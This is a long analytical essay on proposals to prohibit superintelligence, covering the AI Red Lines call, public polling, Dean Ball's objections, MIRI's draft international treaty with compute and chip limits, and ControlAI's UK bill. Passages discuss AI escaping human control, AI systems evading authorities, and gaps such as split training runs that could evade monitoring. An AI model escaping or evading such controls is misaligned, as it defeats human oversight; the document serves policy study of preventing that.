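A month before the statement, on 22 September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at launch. The campaign now claims over 300 people and 90 organisations.

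Many people signed both texts, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Yao and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. But the Red Lines call attracted more senior people from the laboratories. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

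The call is easier to support because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular red line. The organisers offer examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Several AI companies already have internal policies with similar limits.

One example would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The organisers trace this to the consensus among Chinese and Western scientists, but the Beijing red line requires human "approval and assistance". Without the word "assistance", a lab could let an AI design its entire successor once somebody had authorised it. Even if governments adopted every example on the list, a company could still build a superintelligence with human authorisation, provided people could switch it off and it broke none of the other rules.

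The call says more than the statement about how governments might proceed. It envisages a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body that verifies compliance. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. By the end of that year, they wanted either a UN General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states that would open treaty negotiations. Their own account of progress lists workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from over twenty, but no agreement. Workshop participants repeatedly named the same six dangers, including loss of control, and that list is a start on deciding the red lines.

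### What the polls asked

The institute released its poll alongside the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports that 64 per cent of American adults think superhuman AI should never be developed, or should wait until developers can show it is safe and controllable. Thirty per cent of the whole sample chose "never", which leaves about 34 per cent who would wait for proof. So the public's opposition is largely conditional, and strong evidence of safety might also bring the required public support.

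The other headline figure is less reliable. Only 5 per cent wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", and the institute describes these people as the supporters of the status quo. Tegmark used this to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But Bryson Gillette classed 16 per cent as "bought in" to continued development, a group that also includes people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. Their position is arguably closer to the status quo than wanting maximum speed. Another 16 per cent had ambiguous views. The firm's figures for expert-level AI are not quite consistent either. Its summary puts the "bought in" share at just under one in ten, and a later page puts it at 17 per cent.

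Respondents could also support several policies. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73 per cent support and an immediate pause had 64 per cent, so at least 37 per cent of respondents supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may simply have agreed with anything that sounded careful.

People in this poll had just read a description of superhuman AI. According to the description, many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, bringing both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". When respondents rated particular benefits, 67 per cent called solving major scientific problems a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 59 per cent said the same of competing with other countries. Most respondents thus accepted that a ban would have drawbacks, but most still wanted to wait. Everyone read the same description, so the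 poll can't show how much it changed their answers.

Earlier polling suggests that wording has some effect. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities ran a poll, modelled on one by YouGov, that included a question about pausing some AI research. It found slightly lower support than YouGov had, and suggested that its more neutral wording might be the reason. Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reported that 72 per cent of voters in an August YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, wanted to slow AI down, though they did not necessarily want to ban any of it.

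Two polls from September 2026 show how much the choice of question can affect the result. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked likely voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until there were rules and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported 68 per cent support and 25 per cent opposition. A few days later Public First, polling for Politico, asked adults whether to pause development or continue it. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent wanted a pause, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know.

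The large number of "don't know" answers explains some of the difference. Among people who gave an opinion, support was 73 per cent in the first poll and 61 per cent in the second, which narrows the gap from 20 points to 12. The rest could come from the samples or the questions. The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause, safety rules and a ban on superintelligence, so a person who cared only about the rules could say yes to all of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

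Polls differ widely on how many people fear that AI will cause human extinction. In March 2025, 37 per cent told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Fear may well have grown, since the Politico poll came just after several AI researchers publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone. But the 26-point difference doesn't show how much it grew, because being concerned about a risk is not the same as rating it as moderate.

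Competition with China affects people's answers less than politicians' speeches might suggest. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll in which about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The Future of Life Institute's poll found more support for competition, perhaps because it asked whether competing was a good reason to build the technology and didn't name China. Neither poll made people choose between human control and competition. Voters who favour a ban might change their minds if they learned that Chinese companies would keep building the technology, which a treaty is supposed to prevent.

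*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 30 October 2026) reports the newest result, that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

| Date | Pollster and client | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, its own poll | 2,444 US adults | Should government regulate AI, much as it regulates medicines? | 70% yes, 21% no |
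| August 2023 (published) | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | US voters | Slow down AI development and use? | 72% in favour |
| 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once proven safe; 5% as quickly as possible |
| September 2026 (published) | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI for now and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% for, 25% against |
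| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| October 2026 (published) | Associated Press and NORC, their own poll | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| October 2026 (published) | Bryson Gillette | US voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Over half opposed |

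Advocacy groups paid for two of these polls and chose questions that suited their campaigns. But in the independent polls, too, more people want to restrain AI than let it continue as it is. It is much less clear how many would vote for a prohibition if they knew its drawbacks and who would enforce it.

### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks "superintelligence" is too vague a word for a law. In his debate with Tegmark, he imagined an AI system that had solved the open problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than any lawyer and sped up AI research. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doesn't think it would be especially dangerous. He fears that any law broad enough to cover a real superintelligence would also ban this system. In practice, lawmakers might allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because it seemed too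 frightening.

Tegmark answered that a law needn't define superintelligence at all. A regulator could require the maker of any potentially harmful system to show independent experts that it wouldn't, for instance, help terrorists make biological weapons or escape human control. He compared this to the regulation of medicines. After thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, nobody passed a law against pills that leave babies without limbs. Companies instead have to measure all the side effects of a drug and show that its benefits are greater. (Tegmark said the drug had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies, which is wrong. The American regulator had refused to approve it, and most of the victims were in other countries. This helps his argument, because the regulator was holding out for better evidence of safety.)

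That would deal with the problem of defining superintelligence, but, as Ball pointed out, it would also replace the ban with a licensing system. Lawmakers would still have to say which systems need a licence, and "potentially harmful" is about as vague as "superintelligent". The comparison with medicines is also weak because a company may make and test a new drug before anyone approves it, whereas the statement would forbid developing superintelligence at all, since the danger could begin inside the laboratory. Tegmark's other example, nuclear reactors, fits better because the company has to show that the risk of a meltdown is low enough before it starts building.

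Ball also thinks regulators can't easily ask companies to prove a negative. An aircraft maker shows that the turbine blades and hundreds of other parts meet known standards, not that the plane will never crash, and a general AI system has no comparable list of parts. He expects an AI regulator to become very powerful, and he expects threatened industries to use it to block competition, perhaps by demanding that no AI system cause job losses. He concedes that suing companies after the fact isn't enough for the largest disasters.

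Ball's worry about a world authority starts from the condition that scientists must agree superintelligence will be safe. He argues that they can't determine this by speculation, so somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and study it. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this. That group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, would have a monopoly, which Ball considers dangerous in itself. He also doubts that governments would cooperate well enough to set up such a cartel.

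The objection applies to the single international laboratory that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, but not to every ban. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for example, has no exemption for such a laboratory. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz complained that Krishnan and Ball recognised only two choices, building superintelligence as soon as possible or giving a global organisation unchecked power. Scott Alexander asked why even the kind of ban Ball fears would be worse than doing nothing.

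When Ball made these points online, Tegmark replied that people were right to call for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. He seems right, but that is an argument against treating the statement as a finished policy, which the organisers don't claim it is. The preamble says the statement is meant to publicise how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

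Ball's objection is harder to answer when it comes to research. If scientists may not build anything close to a superintelligence, they may never learn enough to agree that one would be safe, and a ban that looks temporary could become permanent. If the law makes exceptions for some scientists, it has to specify who they are and who oversees them. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for never building superintelligence, because the "until proven safe" part was what troubled him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed that part was included to win over people like Ball.

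## MIRI's draft agreement: limits on training, chips and research

In November 2025, within weeks of the Statement on Superintelligence, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty with the limits, inspections and penalties that the statement lacked. They wanted to detail the kind of strong international agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares had called for that September in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has fifteen articles, most with a commentary, and the paper containing it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The researchers call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise, and they don't think governments are ready to sign.

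### Superintelligence as a legal term

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), and not to permit anything that would "materially advance toward ASI". Each party must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition wouldn't automatically cover a system that merely proves theorems and reasons well about law, as Dean Ball had worried any workable definition would. But inspectors couldn't apply it, because they could only confirm that a system met the definition if it caused a catastrophe.

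Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is therefore presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are building. A company that trained a large translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without permission would be in the same legal position as one that openly sought superintelligence. So a court or inspector would work from the limits, and the definition mostly explains their purpose.

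### The limits on training

Article IV prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

The post-training limit matters because many large models already exist. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, lists about 30 models above 10²⁵ as of 2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, and no government could recall them. The draft would let people keep using existing models but is meant to prevent them from making the models much better. The owner of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could add at most about a thirtieth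 of the computation used to train it.

The draft limits each run separately and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could put an old model through twenty runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each below the monitoring threshold, and use well over 10²³ FLOP in total without telling anyone. Adding a sentence to Article II that counts successive runs together would fix this.

MIRI's draft agreement requires a developer to report either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. The developer therefore can't get under a limit by calculating with less precise numbers, as it could have under Miotti and Wasil's treaty.

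To get approval for a training run, a developer shows its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and agree in writing before training starts. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. A European university planning a 10²³ FLOP language model would therefore need both American and Chinese approval, though the Technical Body could make approval easier for fields such as medicine.

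MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost around a million dollars to reach. Scaling laws, which predict how a model's average error at guessing the next word falls as computation grows, are of limited help because they don't show which skills will come with a given error and hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. Given this uncertainty, MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

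Critics could object that a limit at today's frontier would be just as safe and cost much less, since models trained with a hundred times more computation than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit haven't caused a catastrophe. MIRI gives two reasons for the lower limit. The agreement would take a year or two to come into force, and by then 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model. Current models may also be closer to being dangerous than they seem, since AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. Both are decent reasons for a safety margin, but they don't establish how large it should be. MIRI, which calls the number a gamble, is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10²² won't be enough with any methods people develop illegally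 afterwards.

### Finding the chips and watching them

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Article V therefore gives each country 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a facility it has declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same job.

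Owners keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Large data centres can stay where they are once inspectors have access. Each country updates its register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

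The figure of 16 chips comes from the training limits. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, an unmonitored cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about 631,000 seconds, or just over a week, and the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. No real training run keeps its chips fully busy, but an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a run that used those at half efficiency would take the same time.

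People could shorten the training time by pooling their chips. If ten laboratories with 16 chips each trained a single model together and lost no efficiency to distance, training would take 73 days. Their combined chips would legally be a covered cluster, but inspectors might not notice.

The draft's appendix on finding chips gives a timetable by cluster size:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration |
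|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The appendix contradicts Article V, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, but the appendix is probably more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

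Satellites can spot the largest sites by their power lines and waste heat. Since an aluminium smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre, inspectors might visit all smelters to check that none is a disguised data centre. For smaller clusters, authorities would follow sales records from chip makers and server companies, interview technicians who install cooling equipment, run sting operations against smugglers and offer to buy chips.

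The authors think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a secret project gathered 100,000 of them in one place, it could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. The authors reject some people's argument that hunting for old chips is pointless because new ones will soon vastly outnumber them. They answer that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, however large the world's monitored stock becomes.

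Article VI requires tracking new AI chips from the factory to the site where they are installed. A factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, may also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country can build up a stock and then leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty would generally get no AI chips.

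Article VII covers checks on how the chips are used. It would let companies keep running existing models such as the current ChatGPT, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training. Training spreads one job over many chips that constantly exchange results, and with 2025 methods it needs much faster connections than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks, which would make the treaty easier to sign but would also help countries cheat.

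MIRI considered destroying all AI chips instead. A country that wanted to cheat would then have to rebuild the whole industry while other countries watched, which might take a decade or more. MIRI decided against this because people would lose the use of today's AI, and because it thinks monitoring can work.

That judgement has probably aged worse than any other part of the draft. It relied on a claim that the AI models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Under the draft, people could keep running models that do this, but using them to find better training methods would be illegal. To enforce that, an inspector would need to know what a model was working on as well as whether it was running. MIRI had warned that such monitoring might become impossible if AI advanced much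 further before a treaty.

### The ban on research

Article VIII restricts training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or drastically cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training across scattered sites, improvements in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The Technical Body sorts this work into "Controlled" research, which may continue under supervision, and "Banned" research, which countries must prevent and may not fund, publish or teach. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate models, is unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general ability.

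The draft's ban on research applies whether people or machines do the work, and the draft has no separate rule against recursive self-improvement. ControlAI's rule on self-improvement applies only to machines.

To help with enforcement, a whitelist limits training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques that the Technical Body has approved. MIRI expects these to be mostly methods that existed before the agreement. If inspectors find an unfamiliar algorithm in a company's code, they have good evidence that somebody has been doing banned research. The whitelist doesn't cover new ways of prompting a model, because they leave its weights unchanged. It also doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP, so a small group could still test banned ideas on small models, and inspectors would have to find out some other way.

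Article IX sets out some ways to enforce the limits on research. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. They could also track where these people work and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. Each country would set penalties and provide a secure channel for anyone who makes a forbidden discovery by accident to report it. A footnote suggests that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

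Whether monitoring researchers is practical depends on how many people need watching. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Interviewing all of them seems feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics. MIRI admits that a few people using ordinary computers to pursue a quite different approach to AI might escape notice.

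### Why a limit on computation wouldn't last

The draft restricts research because a fixed limit on computation permits more capable AI every year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, to hold AI at the level that 10²⁴ FLOP can reach today, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two, and 1.2 × 10²² after four. The limit would fall below 10²² after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). By then, anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could train such a model in a week.

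A good home computer has perhaps a tenth of the capacity of an H100, so it could perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. At the same rate of progress, and ignoring its smaller memory, a home computer bought a little over five years from now could also do the job in a year. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Cheaper hardware makes this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold gain a year from algorithms, that would cut the cost of a million-dollar training run to around $4,000 in four years. This helps explain why the draft also restricts chip design.

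The threefold estimate may also be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models released between 2023 and 2025 to estimate how fast the training computation needed to reach a given score on a widely used index of AI ability fell. For each score, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any before them. The median across the scores is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average is nearly 60-fold. The results for single scores in the full post on LessWrong range from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is very noisy. The post's overall forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

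Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models. MIRI's researcher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the method overestimates progress, because later models have had more practice at the kind of questions in the index, and many reach their scores by computing for longer when they answer, which shifts computation from training to use. But he agreed that threefold is too low, and his own forecast for one benchmark score implied roughly a 13-fold fall over a year.

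Other estimates vary over the same range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median of about 10-fold using a direct method it calls quite unreliable. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says the requirement falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It adds that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move an estimate by close to a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of only three- to fourfold.

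| Fall in required computation per year | Basis | Time for the limit to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Estimate used in the draft agreement | 4 years 2 months |
| 10-fold | Median of the direct method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 years |
| 16-fold | Median in MIRI's post | 20 months |
| 20-fold | Overall forecast in MIRI's post | 18 months |
| 60-fold | Weighted average in MIRI's post | 13 to 14 months |

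Algorithmic progress of 20-fold a year would use up the whole margin between the two thresholds before the appendix's timetable required countries to register their smallest clusters. The 10²⁴ limit was also based on the algorithms of mid-2025. If progress has been threefold a year since then, a training run at the limit can already match one that would have needed nearly four times as much computation in mid-2025. If progress has been 20-fold a year, it can match one that would have needed over thirty times as much, which is more than GPT-4's training is estimated to have used.

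The faster figures measure how quickly developers catch up with abilities that somebody has already reached. Part of that speed comes from copying a stronger model. A developer can have a large model write the training data for a small one, which then gets most of the ability with far less computation. If nobody were training larger models, there would be no new abilities to copy, and catching up with the old frontier wouldn't by itself lead to superintelligence. The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under the treaty. It is more useful for estimating how quickly people outside the monitored sites could reproduce today's most capable models, which is a serious problem if those models can do AI research.

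### The case against banning research

Scher and colleagues expect readers to object to the research ban, and they agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they argue that a halt requires the ban, because if governments limit only computation, AI will keep improving through better algorithms.

Steady progress would give the inspectors some warning, and they could keep lowering the thresholds, but a sudden advance might give them none. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that no limit on chips would cover it. The draft therefore lets the Technical Body extend the ban to other approaches if they start to look promising.

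This is a good argument that research would have to slow down, but a weaker one that a legal ban would slow it enough. For the hundredfold margin between the thresholds to last twenty years, the requirement could fall by no more than a factor of 1.26 a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress would have to slow to about a fifth of its historical pace if the requirement had been falling threefold a year, and to about a thirteenth if it had been falling 20-fold. MIRI points out that most researchers want to obey the law and keep a job, and that much of the field depends on publications and funding, which governments can restrict. A large slowdown therefore seems plausible, but nobody has tried to impose one on a field with so many trained people and such cheap equipment.

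It is also unclear what inspectors would look for. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gains credited to algorithms come from better data. The draft covers data curation and data generation, but a company that cleans up its medical records to build a diagnostic tool is doing much the same work as one that prepares data for a general model. Using an old, powerful model to write data for a new one is an established technique, so a whitelist of existing methods might well permit it.

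The most awkward problem is that the draft could restrict alignment research, which the halt is supposed to make time for. Many methods for making a model do what people want also make it more capable, and Anthropic's work on having weaker models supervise stronger ones could do both. A new alignment technique wouldn't be on the whitelist at first, so nobody could test it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the Technical Body added it. The draft lets the Technical Body change the list and make exceptions for safety evaluations, but either of the two leading governments could veto its decisions. The amount of alignment research that could continue would depend heavily on how generously the Technical Body used those powers.

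### Inspections, whistleblowers and force

The treaty relies on spying as much as on inspections. Under Article X, the United States and China each gather their own intelligence to check that others comply, and the Technical Body must share everything it learns with both countries. Parties may not interfere with each other's satellites or hide sites from them.

Satellites can't show what a few dozen people are doing inside a military base, so the draft also encourages whistleblowing. Parties must offer asylum or similar protection to people who report violations, and to their families. Confidentiality agreements that would stop someone from reporting are void, and a government that punishes a whistleblower violates the treaty. The authors hope that some people in any secret project will be frightened of what they are building.

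A party that suspects a particular site can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. The host could wipe a computer in that time but could hardly remove thousands of chips unseen. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

The council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Either could also block a formal finding under Article XI that it had broken the agreement, which the council needs before it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips. These procedures might work well enough against a smaller country, but if the United States or China, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence, broke the agreement, the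 other would have little to rely on except its own intelligence agencies and whatever it was prepared to do alone.

The draft allows a country to act alone. A country with a concern about another first asks it for an explanation. The other country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. If this fails, the concerned country can use trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII permits "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. These can target countries inside or outside the agreement if there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence or is about to start.

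Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use them to take territory or change a government. The council reviews each action only afterwards, and in an emergency a country can skip the milder measures. All parties, including the target, agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified action or treat it as an act of aggression.

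The draft makes the air strikes that Yudkowsky demanded in a 2023 essay one step in a legal procedure, with limits that his essay lacked. Many arms-control treaties don't mention force, but its authors think an explicit treaty is more likely to deter potential violators. The promise not to retaliate is the hardest part to believe, especially from a country with nuclear weapons.

### Leaving the agreement and lifting the ban

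The agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a country can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During those months it must give up or disable all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the other countries may still take Protective Actions against it. For the United States, leaving would mean giving up nearly its whole AI industry. Miotti and Wasil's treaty set no such condition on withdrawal.

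The authors recognise that a government determined to build superintelligence might leave the agreement and keep the chips anyway. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement.

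No article specifies when the ban should end. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that the parties might wait until the alignment field has been solving problems successfully for years and there is a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments might add other conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. In the meantime, the Technical Body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to adjust the thresholds. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could change a threshold immediately for up to 30 days.

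The United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves, so they could lift the ban before any of these conditions held. Either country could also keep the ban in place after scientists were satisfied.

MIRI expects the halt to last for decades if necessary. It says a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and that it is easier to shorten a long halt than to extend a short one. Some AI companies hope to shorten the halt by having AI do the alignment research. MIRI doubts that the first systems able to help would solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The early systems might also be misaligned, in which case people would have to get useful work out of systems they couldn't trust.

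## From proposals to bills in Britain and the United States

MIRI's researchers drafted a treaty that they didn't expect governments to sign yet. ControlAI instead asked individual lawmakers to ban superintelligence in their own countries, as a first step towards an international agreement. In September 2026 a Labour MP introduced ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a separate bill in the US Congress. Neither government supports the bill in its legislature.

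### ControlAI's supporters in Parliament

ControlAI's campaign passed 100 British supporters in December 2025, about a year after it began, California Insider reported. The count included MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. By July 2026 the coalition had more than 125 parliamentarians, according to Alex Sobel, a member of the coalition and Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley.

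As Sobel describes it, the coalition's members recognised superintelligence as a threat to global and national security and supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Somebody who wanted only compulsory safety tests could have agreed to that, so joining didn't mean endorsing a ban. The total is also a poor guide to a vote in the House of Commons, because it includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who can't vote there.

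Some in Labour wanted more. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged the government to keep its promise of a law on advanced AI by "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". Sobel proposed an amendment to create a "kill switch" for AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. ControlAI also wrote a complete bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (*UK ASI Draft Bill*).

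### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, counts any AI system as a superintelligence, regardless of how intelligent it is, if it can seriously damage British security by defeating, evading or subverting the authorities (the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police).

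Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime, and so would helping to develop one. A developer who recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so would also be guilty. The army and government departments would not be exempt.

A prosecutor obviously can't wait until a system is able to defeat the army, so much of the draft deals with "precursors" to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list at least these:

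| Precursor | What the list must include | What the draft would do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity designed for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills, and treat deliberate improvement as helping to develop superintelligence |
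| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems carry out largely on their own | Make it a crime to pursue this |

The draft's rules on skills are broad. Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, and report the weak points. The model could break into other networks just as well. If the model needs no real human direction, the company has deliberately improved a listed skill. The draft rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. An AI agent that ran an online shop at a profit and rented its own servers might also have a listed skill, acquiring money.

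A company that improved such a skill by accident would have a better defence. The court would presume that the risk had been substantial, then ask whether the company had considered it properly and whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. The Home Secretary's precautions must include filtering the training data and making sure that training doesn't reward the listed skills, and a company that had ignored the precautions would normally lose. But a model that gets better at programming tends to get better at hacking too, so the developers of most new general-purpose models would need to be ready to defend themselves.

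The draft also seems to prohibit some safety testing. On a literal reading, evaluators who train a model further to bring out a hidden skill are working to improve a precursor skill, and the draft contains no exception for them. The prohibition binds the Crown, so it could also affect the government's AI Security Institute. An exemption for approved evaluators would solve this fairly easily.

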